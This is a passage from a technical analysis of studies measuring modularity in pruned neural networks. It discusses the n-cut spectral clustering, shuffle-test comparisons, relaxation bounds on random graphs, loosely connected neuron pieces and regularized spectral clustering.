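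The effect did not appear in small convolutional networks trained on the same digits. After pruning, their average n-cut was higher, and therefore worse, than that of their shuffled copies, at 10.46 compared with 10.03 without dropout and 10.27 compared with 10.07 with it. None of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies.

### Learning random labels

Training might lower the n-cut just by changing the weights many times, even if the network learns nothing. To check this, Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on images of random noise labeled with random digits. With 60,000 such images, the networks never did better than guessing, even after 1,000 epochs. With 3,000 images, the networks without dropout memorized every label. Each row averages ten networks.

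| Random images | Dropout | Training accuracy | N-cut before pruning | N-cut after pruning | N-cut of shuffles | Networks below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000, for 20 epochs | no | 10% | 10.29 | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000, for 20 epochs | yes | 10% | 10.27 | 9.31 | 9.32 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000, for 1,000 epochs | no | 10% | 10.27 | 9.33 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000, for 1,000 epochs | yes | 10% | 10.27 | 9.30 | 9.31 | 0 of 10 |
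| 3,000, for 100 epochs | no | 100% | 10.09 | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
| 3,000, for 100 epochs | yes | 21% | 10.22 | 8.82 | 8.98 | 6 of 10 |

Networks that learned nothing had about the same n-cut as their shuffles, so changing the weights is not enough to lower it. The networks that memorized the labels had an n-cut 0.41 below their shuffles, compared with 0.30 for networks trained on real digits without dropout. This comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the memorizing networks also saw fewer images and went through 100 epochs of pruning instead of 20. The earlier version of the study also contains some conflicting evidence. With 4 groups, three of the ten dropout networks trained for 1,000 epochs had a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffled copies, although they had learned nothing. This should happen by chance to about one network in 320.

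The memorization result also partly addresses the problem of uneven degrees. In random images, every pixel is equally likely to be bright or dark, so no pixel is useless the way a black corner pixel is. Differences between pixels in the training images therefore can't fully explain the lower n-cut, though the hidden neurons may still have uneven degrees.

The same result is less encouraging for interpretability, because noise with random labels contains no strokes, shapes or other meaningful parts for a group of neurons to specialize in. A network can therefore pass the shuffle test without having modules that a person could understand.

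Filan and colleagues suspected that the n-cut falls when parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this with images of two digits side by side. In the first task, both digits are the same, and the network names that digit. In the second, the digits are unrelated, and the network gives the last digit of their sum, so processing each half of the image separately should help. After pruning, the networks' n-cut was 0.11 below that of their shuffled versions on the first task and 0.72 below on the second, as expected. With images of clothing, however, the differences were 0.35 and 0.41, and the n-cut itself was higher on the second task.

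In another experiment, perceptrons learned to compute 512 polynomials, all sums of the same few terms. Independent computation also helps with this task, and the networks were 1.29 below their shuffles. But training on a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines gave n-cuts between those from training on each kind alone. If each kind of image had its own region of the network, the mixture should have had the lowest n-cut. In his doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) concludes that no simple theory predicts which data sets produce a low n-cut.

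### Networks trained on ImageNet

Filan and colleagues also clustered six published classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They compared each with 100 shuffles. The last column gives the difference between the network and the mean of its shuffles, divided by their standard deviation.

| Network | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Standard deviation | Difference | Standard deviations below the mean |
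|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 0.019 | 5.0% | 22 |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 0.043 | 4.2% | 8 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 0.28 | 7.2% | 2 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.001 | 0.9% | 57 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 0.001 | 1.4% | 60 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 0.007 | 1.1% | 5 |

For ResNet-50, a difference of only 1.4 percent is about 60 standard deviations, because the n-cut of a large network barely varies from one shuffle to the next. The convolutional layers of ResNet-50 have roughly 13 million links between channels. When a shuffle scatters that many weights at random, chance deviations mostly cancel out in the sums that make up the n-cut. A sum of 13 million independent terms typically varies by a few hundredths of a percent, and the standard deviation here is 0.02 percent of the mean.

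Similarly, if a coin lands on heads 51 percent of the time, its share of heads after nine million tosses would be about 60 standard deviations above the share expected from a fair coin. This would leave almost no doubt that the coin is biased, but the bias would still be only one percentage point. The network's figure of 60 is also rough, because Filan and colleagues round the standard deviation to 0.001, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0015.

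These numbers also don't translate directly into probabilities. Inception-V3's n-cut is almost five standard deviations below the mean for its shuffles, yet one of the 100 shuffles scored at least as low, giving a p-value of 0.02. If the n-cuts of shuffles followed a normal distribution, a value that low would occur about once in 400,000 shuffles.

The low n-cuts of the deeper networks come almost entirely from their architecture. Inception-V3's n-cut is 8.09 below the value of 11 for a random partition, and it is still 8.06 below when the weights are shuffled within each layer, so the arrangement of the weights contributes less than half a percent of the reduction. Inception-V3 consists of blocks with several parallel branches, and Filan and colleagues attribute its low n-cut to this modular design.

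K-means was less stable on these networks, probably because of their size, so it needed 100 random starts instead of the usual ten. If one start in ten leads to a good partition, ten starts miss it 35 percent of the time, and 100 starts almost never do. Missing a good partition for the trained network can hide a difference between it and the shuffles, while missing good partitions for the shuffles can exaggerate the difference.

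Even 100 k-means starts were probably too few for ResNet-18. The network has more than a million links, so random placement of the weights should make its shuffled versions differ by only about 0.1 percent. They differ by 3.3 percent, probably because k-means stopped at different local optima.

### Comparing two upper bounds

The n-cuts in these tables are upper bounds on the minimum for both the trained networks and the shuffles. The difference between 8.880 and 9.183 may therefore arise because the trained networks have better partitions, or because the algorithm comes closer to the minimum on them. If training makes the clumps in the eigenvectors more distinct, k-means will have a smaller rounding loss on trained networks even if the best partitions are equally good. Filan's thesis describes the result as a comparison between the partitions that spectral clustering finds on trained networks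 and those it finds on random ones.

The rounding loss could be large enough to affect the comparison between networks and their shuffles. The pruned MNIST networks have n-cuts 3.3 percent lower than their shuffles when trained without dropout and 9.7 percent lower when trained with it. In Zhang and Li's tests, k-means produced n-cuts up to 12.7 percent above the lowest that any method found, although those graphs came from image collections, not networks.

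One can estimate the relaxed value for untrained perceptrons from the distribution of their initial weights, which is uniform by default in Keras, the software Filan and colleagues used. The twelve smallest eigenvalues should be about 0, 0.22 and 0.88, followed by nine values near 0.95, for a total of about 9.6. The algorithm finds partitions with n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, so the minimum lies between the relaxed value and the n-cut found, a range at least 0.6 wide. That is twice the difference between the pruned MNIST networks without dropout and their shuffles. The study's tables do not list eigenvalues for the trained networks, but anyone with the weights could compute them in seconds and run a second solver on both the networks and the shuffles.

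### Whether the difference matters

Despite its title, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a later workshop paper by Casper, Hod and colleagues in the same group, calls image classifiers "often highly clusterable". The first description fits the perceptrons better. Even with dropout, a group sends 70 percent of its edge weight to other groups, so studying one group alone would miss most of its connections.

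Readers of the 2021 study have asked whether a drop in n-cut from about 11 to 8 is significant, and how a network with an n-cut of 9 differs from one with an n-cut of 5. With 12 groups, the average share of a group's weight that leaves the group is 92 percent at an n-cut of 11, 75 percent at 9, 67 percent at 8 and 42 percent at 5. One reader would have preferred to divide the weight between groups by the total weight in the graph, which gives the same percentages if the groups have equal volumes.

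A weak division could still be useful if the groups did different jobs. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with 16 groups for small networks and 32 for ImageNet classifiers. They split each group by layer, disabled one piece at a time and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from disabling random sets of neurons of the same size in the same layer. Unusually many of the pieces were among the most damaging, but the average piece did roughly 30 percent more damage than a random set in perceptrons and roughly 30 percent less in small convolutional networks.

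Hod and colleagues found almost no sign that clusters specialize in particular classes, such as one digit. Disabling a cluster in a perceptron spread the damage more evenly over the ten digits than disabling a random set of neurons did. But a single artificial image could often activate a whole cluster more strongly than a random set, which suggests that the cluster's neurons respond to related features.

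No independent group appears to have repeated the shuffle test on image classifiers, though later studies use related methods for other purposes. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) examines networks trained with a penalty that encourages modules, and sets the number of modules by the largest gap between successive eigenvalues instead of fixing it at 12. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applies spectral clustering to recurrent networks with 2 to 10 groups. It keeps the k-means result that scores best on the final measure of modularity, instead of the one with the smallest sum of squared distances.

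## Two clusters in the same classifiers: a cut between layers

The perceptrons that pass the shuffle test with 12 groups fail it with 2. Filan and colleagues tested pruned perceptrons with different numbers of groups. They trained ten networks for each row and column below and compared each network with 320 shuffled copies.

| Groups | MNIST | Shuffles | Below all shuffles | MNIST with dropout | Shuffles | Below all shuffles |
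|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0 of 10 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 2.042 | 7 of 10 | 1.840 | 2.039 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 4.556 | 4.710 | 10 of 10 | 4.222 | 4.712 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 7.137 | 7.397 | 10 of 10 | 6.688 | 7.421 | 10 of 10 |

The results on Fashion-MNIST are similar. With two groups, the n-cuts are 0.319 for trained networks and 0.313 for shuffles without dropout, and 0.312 for both with dropout. No network has a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, every network does, except one network in one condition.

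For MNIST with dropout, the advantage of the trained networks is 0.20 with 4 groups, 0.49 with 7, 0.73 with 10 and 0.90 with 12. Dividing each number by k − 2, where k is the number of groups, gives 0.09 or 0.10 every time. Each group after the second therefore adds about the same amount, and the first two add nothing. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for any number of groups that is not too small, but they do not explain why two is too small. The sizes of the layers may explain why, though the calculations that follow are inferences from those sizes, not results from the study.

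### The cheapest division follows the layers

If the mean absolute weight is the same in every layer of the standard perceptron, we can count edges instead of adding up weights. There are 784 × 256 = 200,704 edges between the input and the first hidden layer, 65,536 between each pair of adjacent hidden layers, and 2,560 between the last hidden layer and the output.

Now put the input and the first hidden layer in one group and everything else in the other. This cuts 65,536 edges. The volumes are 466,944 and 332,800, so

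n-cut = 65,536/466,944 + 65,536/332,800 = 0.337

A random division into two groups has an n-cut of about 1. Cutting one layer later, after the second hidden layer, gives an n-cut of 0.434. The value of 0.337 is close to all the n-cuts in the first row of the table.

Shuffling rearranges the weights within a layer but leaves their total unchanged. A cut exactly between two layers therefore has the same value in a trained network and in all its shuffled copies. If the algorithm always returned the same such cut, the test would find no difference between the network and its copies.

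The agreement with 0.337 depends on assuming that the mean weight is equal across layers. If first-layer weights were half as large as the others on average, the value of the same cut would be 0.44, and if they were twice as large, it would be 0.27. But shuffling preserves the layer totals, whatever they are.

### Neurons on the wrong side

The algorithm does not return exactly this cut, since the shuffles of one network differ from one another and networks trained with dropout have a higher n-cut than their shuffles (0.332 versus 0.323). The neurons it groups differently are probably in the second hidden layer. In the graph with equal weights, such a neuron has as many edges to the first hidden layer as to the third, so moving it to the other group would not change the total weight of the cut edges and would only make the volumes less equal.

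After pruning, these neurons keep on average about 26 connections on each side, but by chance one might keep 33 to the first hidden layer and 19 to the third. Moving that neuron to the group that contains the input layer lowers the n-cut. A rough calculation that assumes all surviving weights are the same size suggests that k-means moves about 20 of the 256 neurons in a shuffled network, which lowers the n-cut from 0.337 to about 0.327.

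Trained networks have slightly higher n-cuts than shuffled ones, perhaps because training leaves fewer neurons that can be moved across the cut to lower the n-cut. A useful neuron probably has strong incoming and outgoing weights, which keeps the two totals similar. Shuffling breaks this link, so more neurons have much more weight on one side than the other. Nobody has checked this explanation.

The test can sometimes detect a difference between a network and its copies with two groups. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* also reports on perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With two groups, nine of ten networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 copies, both without dropout (on average 0.306 for the networks and 0.313 for the copies) and with it (0.290 and 0.308). With four groups and no dropout, only one of the same ten networks did. An exact cut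 between layers has the same n-cut in a network and its copies, so the difference at two groups must come from neurons that the algorithm separates from the rest of their layer, or from a different kind of partition.

### A lower bound for two groups

In the graph with equal weights, all neurons in a layer have the same neighbours, so we can choose each eigenvector to be one of two kinds. In the first kind, the entries add up to zero within every layer, so the average over any neuron's neighbours is zero and the eigenvalue is 1. In the second kind, all neurons in a layer have the same value, so we can find these eigenvectors from a graph of six vertices in a row, one per layer, with the edge totals as weights.

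The six eigenvalues of this small graph are 0, 0.203, 0.894, 1.106, 1.797 and 2. The second smallest is the relaxed value for two groups, which gives

0.203 ≤ optimal n-cut ≤ 0.337

The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.203 has the entries 1.00 on the input, 0.80 on the first hidden layer, −0.48 on the second, −1.57 on the third, −2.01 on the fourth and −2.53 on the output. The sign changes between the first and second hidden layers, which is the cut between layers with the lowest value, so rounding by sign finds that cut. The difference of 0.134 arises because the eigenvector changes gradually, as it does on the ring. Moving any single neuron to the other cluster doesn't improve the cut, so most of the difference is probably relaxation gap.

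More groups are also easy to place on top of this cut. Divide each side at random into smaller groups of equal size. However the weights are arranged, each additional group adds about 1 to the n-cut, and the total is

n-cut ≈ k − 2 + cost of the cut between layers

With equal mean weights, this is 2.34 for four groups and 10.34 for twelve. The relaxed value is 2.10 for four groups and 10.10 for twelve, because the fourth through kth eigenvalues are all 1. The difference is 0.24 in both cases, even without randomness in the weights.

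### Twelve groups before training

The estimate of 9.6 for the relaxed value of an untrained perceptron combines these layer eigenvalues with the effect of random weights. Keras draws initial weights uniformly from a range that is narrower for wider layers, so first-layer weights are about 30 percent smaller than those between hidden layers. This difference changes the second and third eigenvalues to 0.22 and 0.88. If all weights within a layer were equal, the other nine eigenvalues would be 1 and the total would be 10.10.

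Random differences between the weights lower those nine values. For a matrix of independent random entries with a rows, b columns and standard deviation σ, the largest singular value (the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector) is about σ(√a + √b). Subtracting the mean weight and dividing by the square roots of the degrees gives a largest singular value of about 0.047 for the input and first hidden layer, and 0.050 for the last two hidden layers. The layers reinforce one another slightly, so the nine eigenvalues should be near 0.945:

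0 + 0.22 + 0.88 + 9 × 0.945 ≈ 9.6

This is a rough estimate, since the formula describes very large matrices and the nine eigenvalues are not all equal.

With the initial weights, the n-cut of the cut between layers also rises to 0.38, so cutting there and dividing both sides at random gives an n-cut of 10.38. The algorithm's n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4 are hardly better. Most of the drop from 11 to 10.3 therefore comes from the layers, and twelve eigenvectors and ten runs of k-means lower the n-cut by at most about 0.2 more.

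Unpruned networks trained on MNIST without dropout have an n-cut of 10.024, compared with 10.165 for their shuffled copies. The gap between the relaxed value and the n-cut found is at least 0.6, more than four times this difference of 0.14. The difference is also less consistent with fewer groups, and with 4 groups only one of ten such networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies.

Pruning widens the range between the relaxed value and the n-cut the algorithm finds. Setting 90 percent of the weights to zero raises the standard deviation of all the weights from 0.58 to about 3 times their mean, if the remaining weights are equally large. The random part of the spectrum grows in proportion, from about 0.055 to about 0.29. For twelve groups, this puts the relaxed value of a shuffled network near 7.4, while the algorithm finds partitions with an n-cut of 9.18. Without dropout, the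 trained networks' advantage is 0.30, a sixth of that range.

### How far the relaxation falls short on random graphs

For two groups and a random matrix, mathematicians know how much of such a range is relaxation gap and how much is rounding loss. In *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019) study symmetric matrices with Gaussian entries, where every row is given a sign to make the sum of the entries, each multiplied by the signs of its row and column, as large as possible. In suitable units, the largest eigenvalue gives an upper bound of 2, and the relaxation gap is the difference between this bound and the true maximum of about 1.526. Taking the signs of the top eigenvector achieves 1.273, and the rounding loss is the difference between this value and the true maximum.

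These numbers carry over to sparse graphs. Dembo, Montanari and Sen (2015), in *Extremal Cuts of Sparse Random Graphs*, proved that the minimum bisection of a random graph depends on the same constant when the degree is large. If every vertex has d edges, the best n-cut for two equal groups is about 1 − 1.526/√d. With 51 edges per vertex, as many as a pruned neuron in the second hidden layer has, the three costs are approximately

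- relaxed value: 0.72
- optimal n-cut: 0.79
- n-cut found by the signs of the eigenvector: 0.82

The relaxation gap is nearly twice the rounding loss. The proportions may differ in the study, which divides layered perceptrons into twelve groups, but the example shows that neither error disappears on a graph without structure, however large the graph is.

The two errors also differ in how well an algorithm can reduce them. Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein cite an algorithm by Andrea Montanari that gets arbitrarily close to 1.526, assuming a widely believed conjecture from physics. But they give evidence that no efficient algorithm can certify an upper bound below 2. They construct matrices that have the same eigenvalues as random ones but hide a sign pattern with a value close to 2. An algorithm that certified such a bound for random matrices would have to distinguish them from the constructed ones,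 which a large class of algorithms cannot do. *Certifying solution geometry in random CSPs* (2021) cites a related theorem that does not depend on a conjecture. It shows that the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a family of increasingly strong semidefinite relaxations, cannot improve on the eigenvalue bound for this problem in less than exponential time.

With k groups, the evidence concerns the largest cut instead of the smallest. Bandeira, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *Spectral Planting and the Hardness of Refuting Cuts, Colorability, and Communities*, hide a partition in a random graph where every vertex has the same number of edges and all the vertices in a group have the same number of neighbours in each of the other groups. The partition then corresponds exactly to eigenvectors, as in the six-neuron network with equal cross-weights. If the numbers of neighbours varied at random, the partition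 and the noise would combine into a more extreme eigenvalue that reveals the partition. Fixing the numbers prevents this, so a stronger partition can stay hidden.

The evidence that the eigenvalue bound is the best one that can be computed efficiently is strongest when the number of edges per vertex is much larger than k². For twelve groups, k² is 144, and hidden neurons in the pruned networks have far fewer connections on average. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a better relaxation would narrow the range for shuffled networks much, so a better search for partitions is more promising.

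### Whether the errors cancel

The shuffle test does not require the true minimum if the algorithm is equally far from it on trained networks and their shuffled copies. This is a reasonable assumption because Filan and colleagues use the same code, number of groups and number of random starts for both, and any error is an overestimate, since no partition can have an n-cut below the minimum. Networks that failed to learn random labels also had the same n-cut as their shuffled copies, so training alone does not bias the comparison.

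However, those networks were about as random as their shuffled copies, and k-means may have an easier task on networks with structure. *Optimization on Sparse Random Hypergraphs and Spin Glasses* (2016) describes random graphs with two hidden halves. If edges within the halves are much more likely than edges between them, the hidden division is the minimum bisection. If the difference is small, some other bisection cuts fewer edges. An algorithm may therefore come closer to the minimum on a trained network than on its shuffled copies, which would exaggerate the trained network's advantage.

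The algorithm's error can also be larger on the trained network than on its copies. Before pruning, the ten CIFAR-10 perceptrons trained without dropout had n-cuts of 2.41 to 2.45 with four groups, above all their copies, which averaged about 2.25. But every trained network has a partition whose n-cut is 2 plus that of the cut between layers, and the cut between layers has the same n-cut in the copies. Before pruning, the copies have few chance patterns that could lower the n-cut, so a partition of this kind probably accounts for most of their 2.25. If so, the trained networks have a partition with nearly the same n-cut, and the algorithm's results were 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

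Even copies of the same network may have different errors. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports that the n-cuts of shuffles form two separate peaks for some unpruned networks, but gives no explanation. One possible explanation is that k-means stops at different cuts. In the graph with equal weights, it can stop at the cut after the first hidden layer or at the one after the second, whose n-cut is 0.10 higher. Two equally common peaks 0.10 apart would have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the published values for MNIST networks without dropout range from 0.03 to 0.07. If so, k-means can shift a single n-cut by most of the 0.14 that separates trained, unpruned networks from their shuffles.

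So the errors probably cancel in part, but we can't tell from the n-cuts how large the remaining error is or which side it favours. It matters less for pruned networks trained with dropout, whose advantage is 0.90, than for unpruned ones.

Even with perfect cancellation, the n-cut would be a fairly insensitive way to detect structure. Dembo and colleagues compare tests that decide whether a random graph has two hidden halves. With 51 edges per vertex on average, the best efficient tests succeed if a vertex has about 29 neighbours in its own half and 22 in the other. A test based on the exact minimum bisection is guaranteed to succeed only if those numbers are about 31 and 20. A trained network could therefore contain groups that other methods would find, even if its lowest n-cut is no lower than that of its shuffles.

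### What the eigenvalues would settle

The algorithm already computes the first twelve eigenvectors of every network and every shuffle, so getting their eigenvalues takes no extra computation. Adding up each set of twelve would replace the rough estimates of 9.6 and 7.4 with exact lower bounds.

The strongest possible result would be a trained network whose partition has a lower cut value than the relaxed value of its shuffles, because no partition of those shuffles could then match it. This is unlikely for the MNIST networks, whose partitions have cut values of 10.024 and 8.880, compared with estimated relaxed values of 9.6 and 7.4 for their shuffles. The available lower bounds are probably too weak to prove that trained networks have better partitions than their shuffles.

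The eigenvalues would still allow a comparison without k-means. A computer can find their sum to any accuracy needed, so a lower sum for the trained network would reflect a real difference between the graphs, not a poor local optimum. However, it would not prove that the trained network's best partition has a lower n-cut. In the six-neuron network, moving the cross-connections to the first layer lowered the relaxed value from 0.182 to 0.165, but the best n-cut stayed the same. Comparing the best partitions would still require a second solver.

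With two groups, the second eigenvalue and its eigenvector would directly test the explanation based on layers. If it is correct, the eigenvalue should be about 0.2, or slightly less after pruning, in both trained and shuffled networks, and the eigenvector's values should fall from layer to layer. A much smaller eigenvalue, or an eigenvector that divides neurons within layers, would show that the explanation is wrong.

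## Networks with nearly disconnected neurons

The n-cut keeps an algorithm from splitting off a single neuron, because a group of one neuron always has a term of 1, but the algorithm can still split off a pair. Suppose pruning removes every connection of an input pixel and a hidden neuron except the one between them. No edges leave this pair, so its term in the n-cut is 0, the lowest possible value, whatever the size of the remaining weight.

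Such a disconnected piece also adds an eigenvalue of 0. If y is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, the sum of A_ij (y_i − y_j)² over all edges is 0. No term is negative, so y has the same value at both ends of every edge. This makes y constant on each connected component (a set of vertices linked to one another and to nothing else), though its value can differ between components. Von Luxburg uses this argument to prove that a graph has as many zero eigenvalues as components.

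In the toy network with blocks P and Q, let input 5 connect only to a new, fifth hidden neuron, with weight 1. Separating P from the rest still gives an n-cut of 0.148, but separating the new pair gives 0. The second eigenvalue is also 0, so the relaxed value, the optimum and the n-cut found are all 0, but the partition does not reveal the two blocks.

### Counting loose pieces

If m loose pieces take up m of the 12 groups, the rest of the network has only 12 − m groups to fill. A random division into that many groups costs about one less than their number, so

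n-cut ≈ 11 − m

Sparse networks have somewhat lower n-cuts. For shuffles of the pruned MNIST perceptrons, the n-cut is 2.04 with 4 groups and 4.71 with 7, an increase of about 0.89 per additional group. A partition into 12 groups, five of them loose pieces, should therefore have an n-cut of about 4.7, as with 7 groups.

Values this low occur in the experiments where Filan and colleagues penalized large weights during training. L1 regularization penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and L2 regularization penalizes the sum of their squares. Each row of the table shows averages over five pruned networks. VGG is the version of VGG-16 they trained on CIFAR-10.

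| Network and data | Regularization | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Networks below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | L1 | 10.063 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | L1 | 9.94 | 4.59 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | L1 | 9.31 | 3.05 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | L1 | 10.28 | 8.62 | 0 of 5 |
| Perceptron, polynomials | L1 | 6.665 | 8.468 | 5 of 5 |
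| Perceptron, MNIST | L2 | 8.335 | 8.599 | 3 of 5 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | L2 | 8.524 | 8.746 | 3 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | none | 8.133 | 3.603 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout | 6.341 | 7.977 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | L1 | 4.701 | 0.741 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | L2 | 8.701 | 1.730 | 0 of 5 |

The shuffled VGG networks with L1 regularization have the lowest n-cut in the table. On average, only 6 percent of a group's edge weight goes to other groups, even though the weights are in random positions.

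Nearly disconnected pieces would explain the low n-cuts for shuffled networks, though this is an inference, since Filan and colleagues do not explain them. An n-cut of 2.72 fits about eight such pieces by the simple formula, or seven by comparison with the other MNIST shuffles. An n-cut of 0.741 fits about ten, or somewhat fewer if VGG's many layers also lower the n-cut.

Two calculations support it. The twelve smallest eigenvalues add up to no more than the n-cut, so a shuffle with an n-cut of 2.72 must have at least seven eigenvalues below 0.5. Groups made of whole layers can't explain an n-cut this low, because such a group needs two adjacent layers to have any internal edges. The perceptron's six layers allow at most three such groups, and the other nine groups would add roughly 8 to the n-cut. A list of the group sizes would settle the question, but the study's tables don't include one.

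### How shuffling creates loose pieces

L1 regularization tends to leave a few strong weights among many that are close to zero. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained perceptrons on five arithmetic tasks and silenced the weights one at a time to find those that mattered for each task. With a strong L1 penalty, a small share of the weights could do a task almost as well as the full network. With an L2 penalty, the selected share was larger but preserved less of the accuracy. Shi and colleagues explain that L2 mainly shrinks weights without setting them exactly to zero. They measured the weights' effect on the tasks and did not compute n-cuts.

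Suppose that 256 of the 65,536 weights between each pair of adjacent hidden layers are strong, so a neuron has on average one strong link to each neighbouring layer. If shuffling places them at random, a strong link between the second and third hidden layers has a probability of about e⁻⁴, or 1.8 percent, of being the only one for both of its neurons. About five pairs of neurons between these layers are then nearly disconnected from the rest of the network. If the strong link has weight 1 and the pair's other 100 links each have weight 0.001, only 0.1/2.1 = 4.8 percent of the pair's edge weight leaves it, counting the strong link once for each neuron.

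Training should remove strong weights into neurons that have no strong outgoing weights, because these weights hardly affect the output but still add to the penalty. The remaining strong weights therefore tend to form chains from input to output, and shuffling breaks these chains.

This explanation does not cover every row. The shuffles of the polynomial networks have an ordinary n-cut of 8.47 despite L1 regularization, perhaps because 512 outputs that each combine several terms require many strong weights. The VGG shuffles have a low n-cut even without a penalty. Batch normalization may be responsible. In the graph, a channel's weights are divided by the standard deviation of its responses, so a channel that hardly responds can have very heavy edges.

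### The networks that were trained again

Filan and colleagues also occasionally found an n-cut near zero in perceptrons trained with L2 regularization, apparently because small sets of neurons were "effectively disconnected from the rest of the network". When a network is partitioned into 12 groups, an n-cut near zero requires about eleven such sets. They retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero, because they felt that the low values did not reflect how clusterable the bulk of the network was.

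The reason for replacing the network is sound, since a partition into eleven tiny pieces and one huge group gives no information about the huge group. But the researchers could have kept the network and changed the measurement, for example by removing the loose pieces and clustering the rest. If L2 regularization often produces loose pieces, the published networks are not typical of networks trained with it. The study doesn't report how many networks were replaced or the exact threshold. If one network in six had an n-cut of 0, including it would lower the MNIST average from 8.3 to 6.9.

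The selection probably made the results less favourable to the study's main claim. Shuffling would reconnect the loose pieces of a near-zero network, so that network would easily have passed the test. Networks with only one or two loose pieces could still be selected, however, and Filan and colleagues describe no similar rule for the shuffled copies. The L1 rows may therefore compare trained networks with few loose pieces to shuffled copies with many. If so, "0 of 5" is not evidence that L1 regularization makes networks less modular than chance.

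A few nearly disconnected groups of channels could also explain an unusual result for small convolutional networks with L2 regularization. Pruning usually lowers the n-cut, but it raised the average for the five networks trained on MNIST from 8.05 to 10.75. Before pruning, all five had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles, which averaged 10.25. After pruning, none did. On Fashion-MNIST, the n-cut likewise rose from 9.30 to 10.45. Two or three groups of channels linked only by tiny weights would produce this pattern, because pruning sets those weights to zero and the method then drops the channels. Filan and colleagues acknowledge that L1 and L2 regularization sometimes produce "spuriously clusterable networks".

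This problem does not appear to affect the main results for perceptrons. A single loose piece would bring the n-cut for two groups close to 0, but it is 0.31 to 0.33 in pruned networks trained without a penalty or with dropout. The CIFAR-10 perceptrons in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* show no sign of loose pieces either. With four groups, a loose piece would lower a network's n-cut by about 0.9, but the n-cuts of these networks have a standard deviation of only 0.14 without dropout and 0.09 with it. Loose pieces therefore do not explain their average n-cuts, which are 2.06 without dropout and 1.84 with it, compared with 2.00 for both sets of shuffles.

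### When the best partition is useless

The error comes from the rounding on the cockroach graph and from the relaxation on the ring. When a network has loose pieces, both steps may be almost perfect, and the problem is the objective. An exact solver would return the same tiny groups, and a better heuristic might find even more of them. Limiting group sizes, as in balanced partitioning, would exclude loose pieces, but it would also force real modules into sizes chosen in advance.

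According to *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, dropping neurons without any connections makes the clustering more stable. But this doesn't remove two neurons that are connected only to each other. The lesion tests by Hod and colleagues skip pieces of clusters that contain only one neuron, so such a pair would use up one of the clusters without ever being tested.

Near-zero eigenvalues are ambiguous for the same reason. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* treats them as a sign of modules, in a graph that links neurons in the same layer if they have similar inputs. A task with four independent functions should give four such eigenvalues. But L1 regularization made the spectra unstable, and a penalty on neural activity left some neurons permanently inactive, which also disturbed the eigenvalues. To fix this, the paper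 multiplies each neuron's squared activity by its squared outgoing weights in the penalty. A neuron with weak outgoing weights then has almost no penalty and can become active again.

The flaw matters more if training rewards a low n-cut. According to the documentation of HumanCompatibleAI's *nn-clustering-pytorch* (2020), the group's later code, too strong a reward may disconnect a network's inputs from its outputs.

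### Adding a small weight to every pair

Statisticians have found the same problem in social networks. Zhang and Rohe (2018), in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*, study dangling sets, which are sets of g vertices that form a tree and have a single edge to the rest of the graph. If every edge has weight 1, such a set has a volume of 2g − 1 and a conductance of 1/(2g − 1). If a graph has two hidden halves and edges within a half are nine times as likely as edges between them, each half has a conductance of about 0.1. A dangling set of six vertices has a conductance of 1/11, or about 0.091, which is lower than that of the real division.

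Zhang and Rohe prove that in sparse random graphs, the expected number of dangling sets of any fixed size grows in proportion to the number of vertices. They also prove that Q dangling sets of g vertices each produce at least Q/2 eigenvalues no larger than 1/(g − 1), provided the rest of the graph is large enough. With 24 dangling sets of six vertices, at least twelve eigenvalues are 0.2 or less, so the first twelve eigenvectors may describe little besides these sets. The strong weights of a shuffled network form a sparse random graph of this kind.

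The remedy, regularized spectral clustering, changes the graph and leaves the training alone. It adds a weight of τ/N to every pair of the N vertices, including each vertex paired with itself, so that every degree increases by τ. The share of edge weight leaving a group S becomes

(W(S, V∖S) + τ |S| |V∖S| / N) / (vol(S) + τ |S|)

where |S| is the number of vertices in S. In the toy network with the loose pair, N is 10 and the average degree is 5.4. The n-cuts for different values of τ are:

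| Division | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose pair / the rest | 0 | 0.427 | 0.766 |
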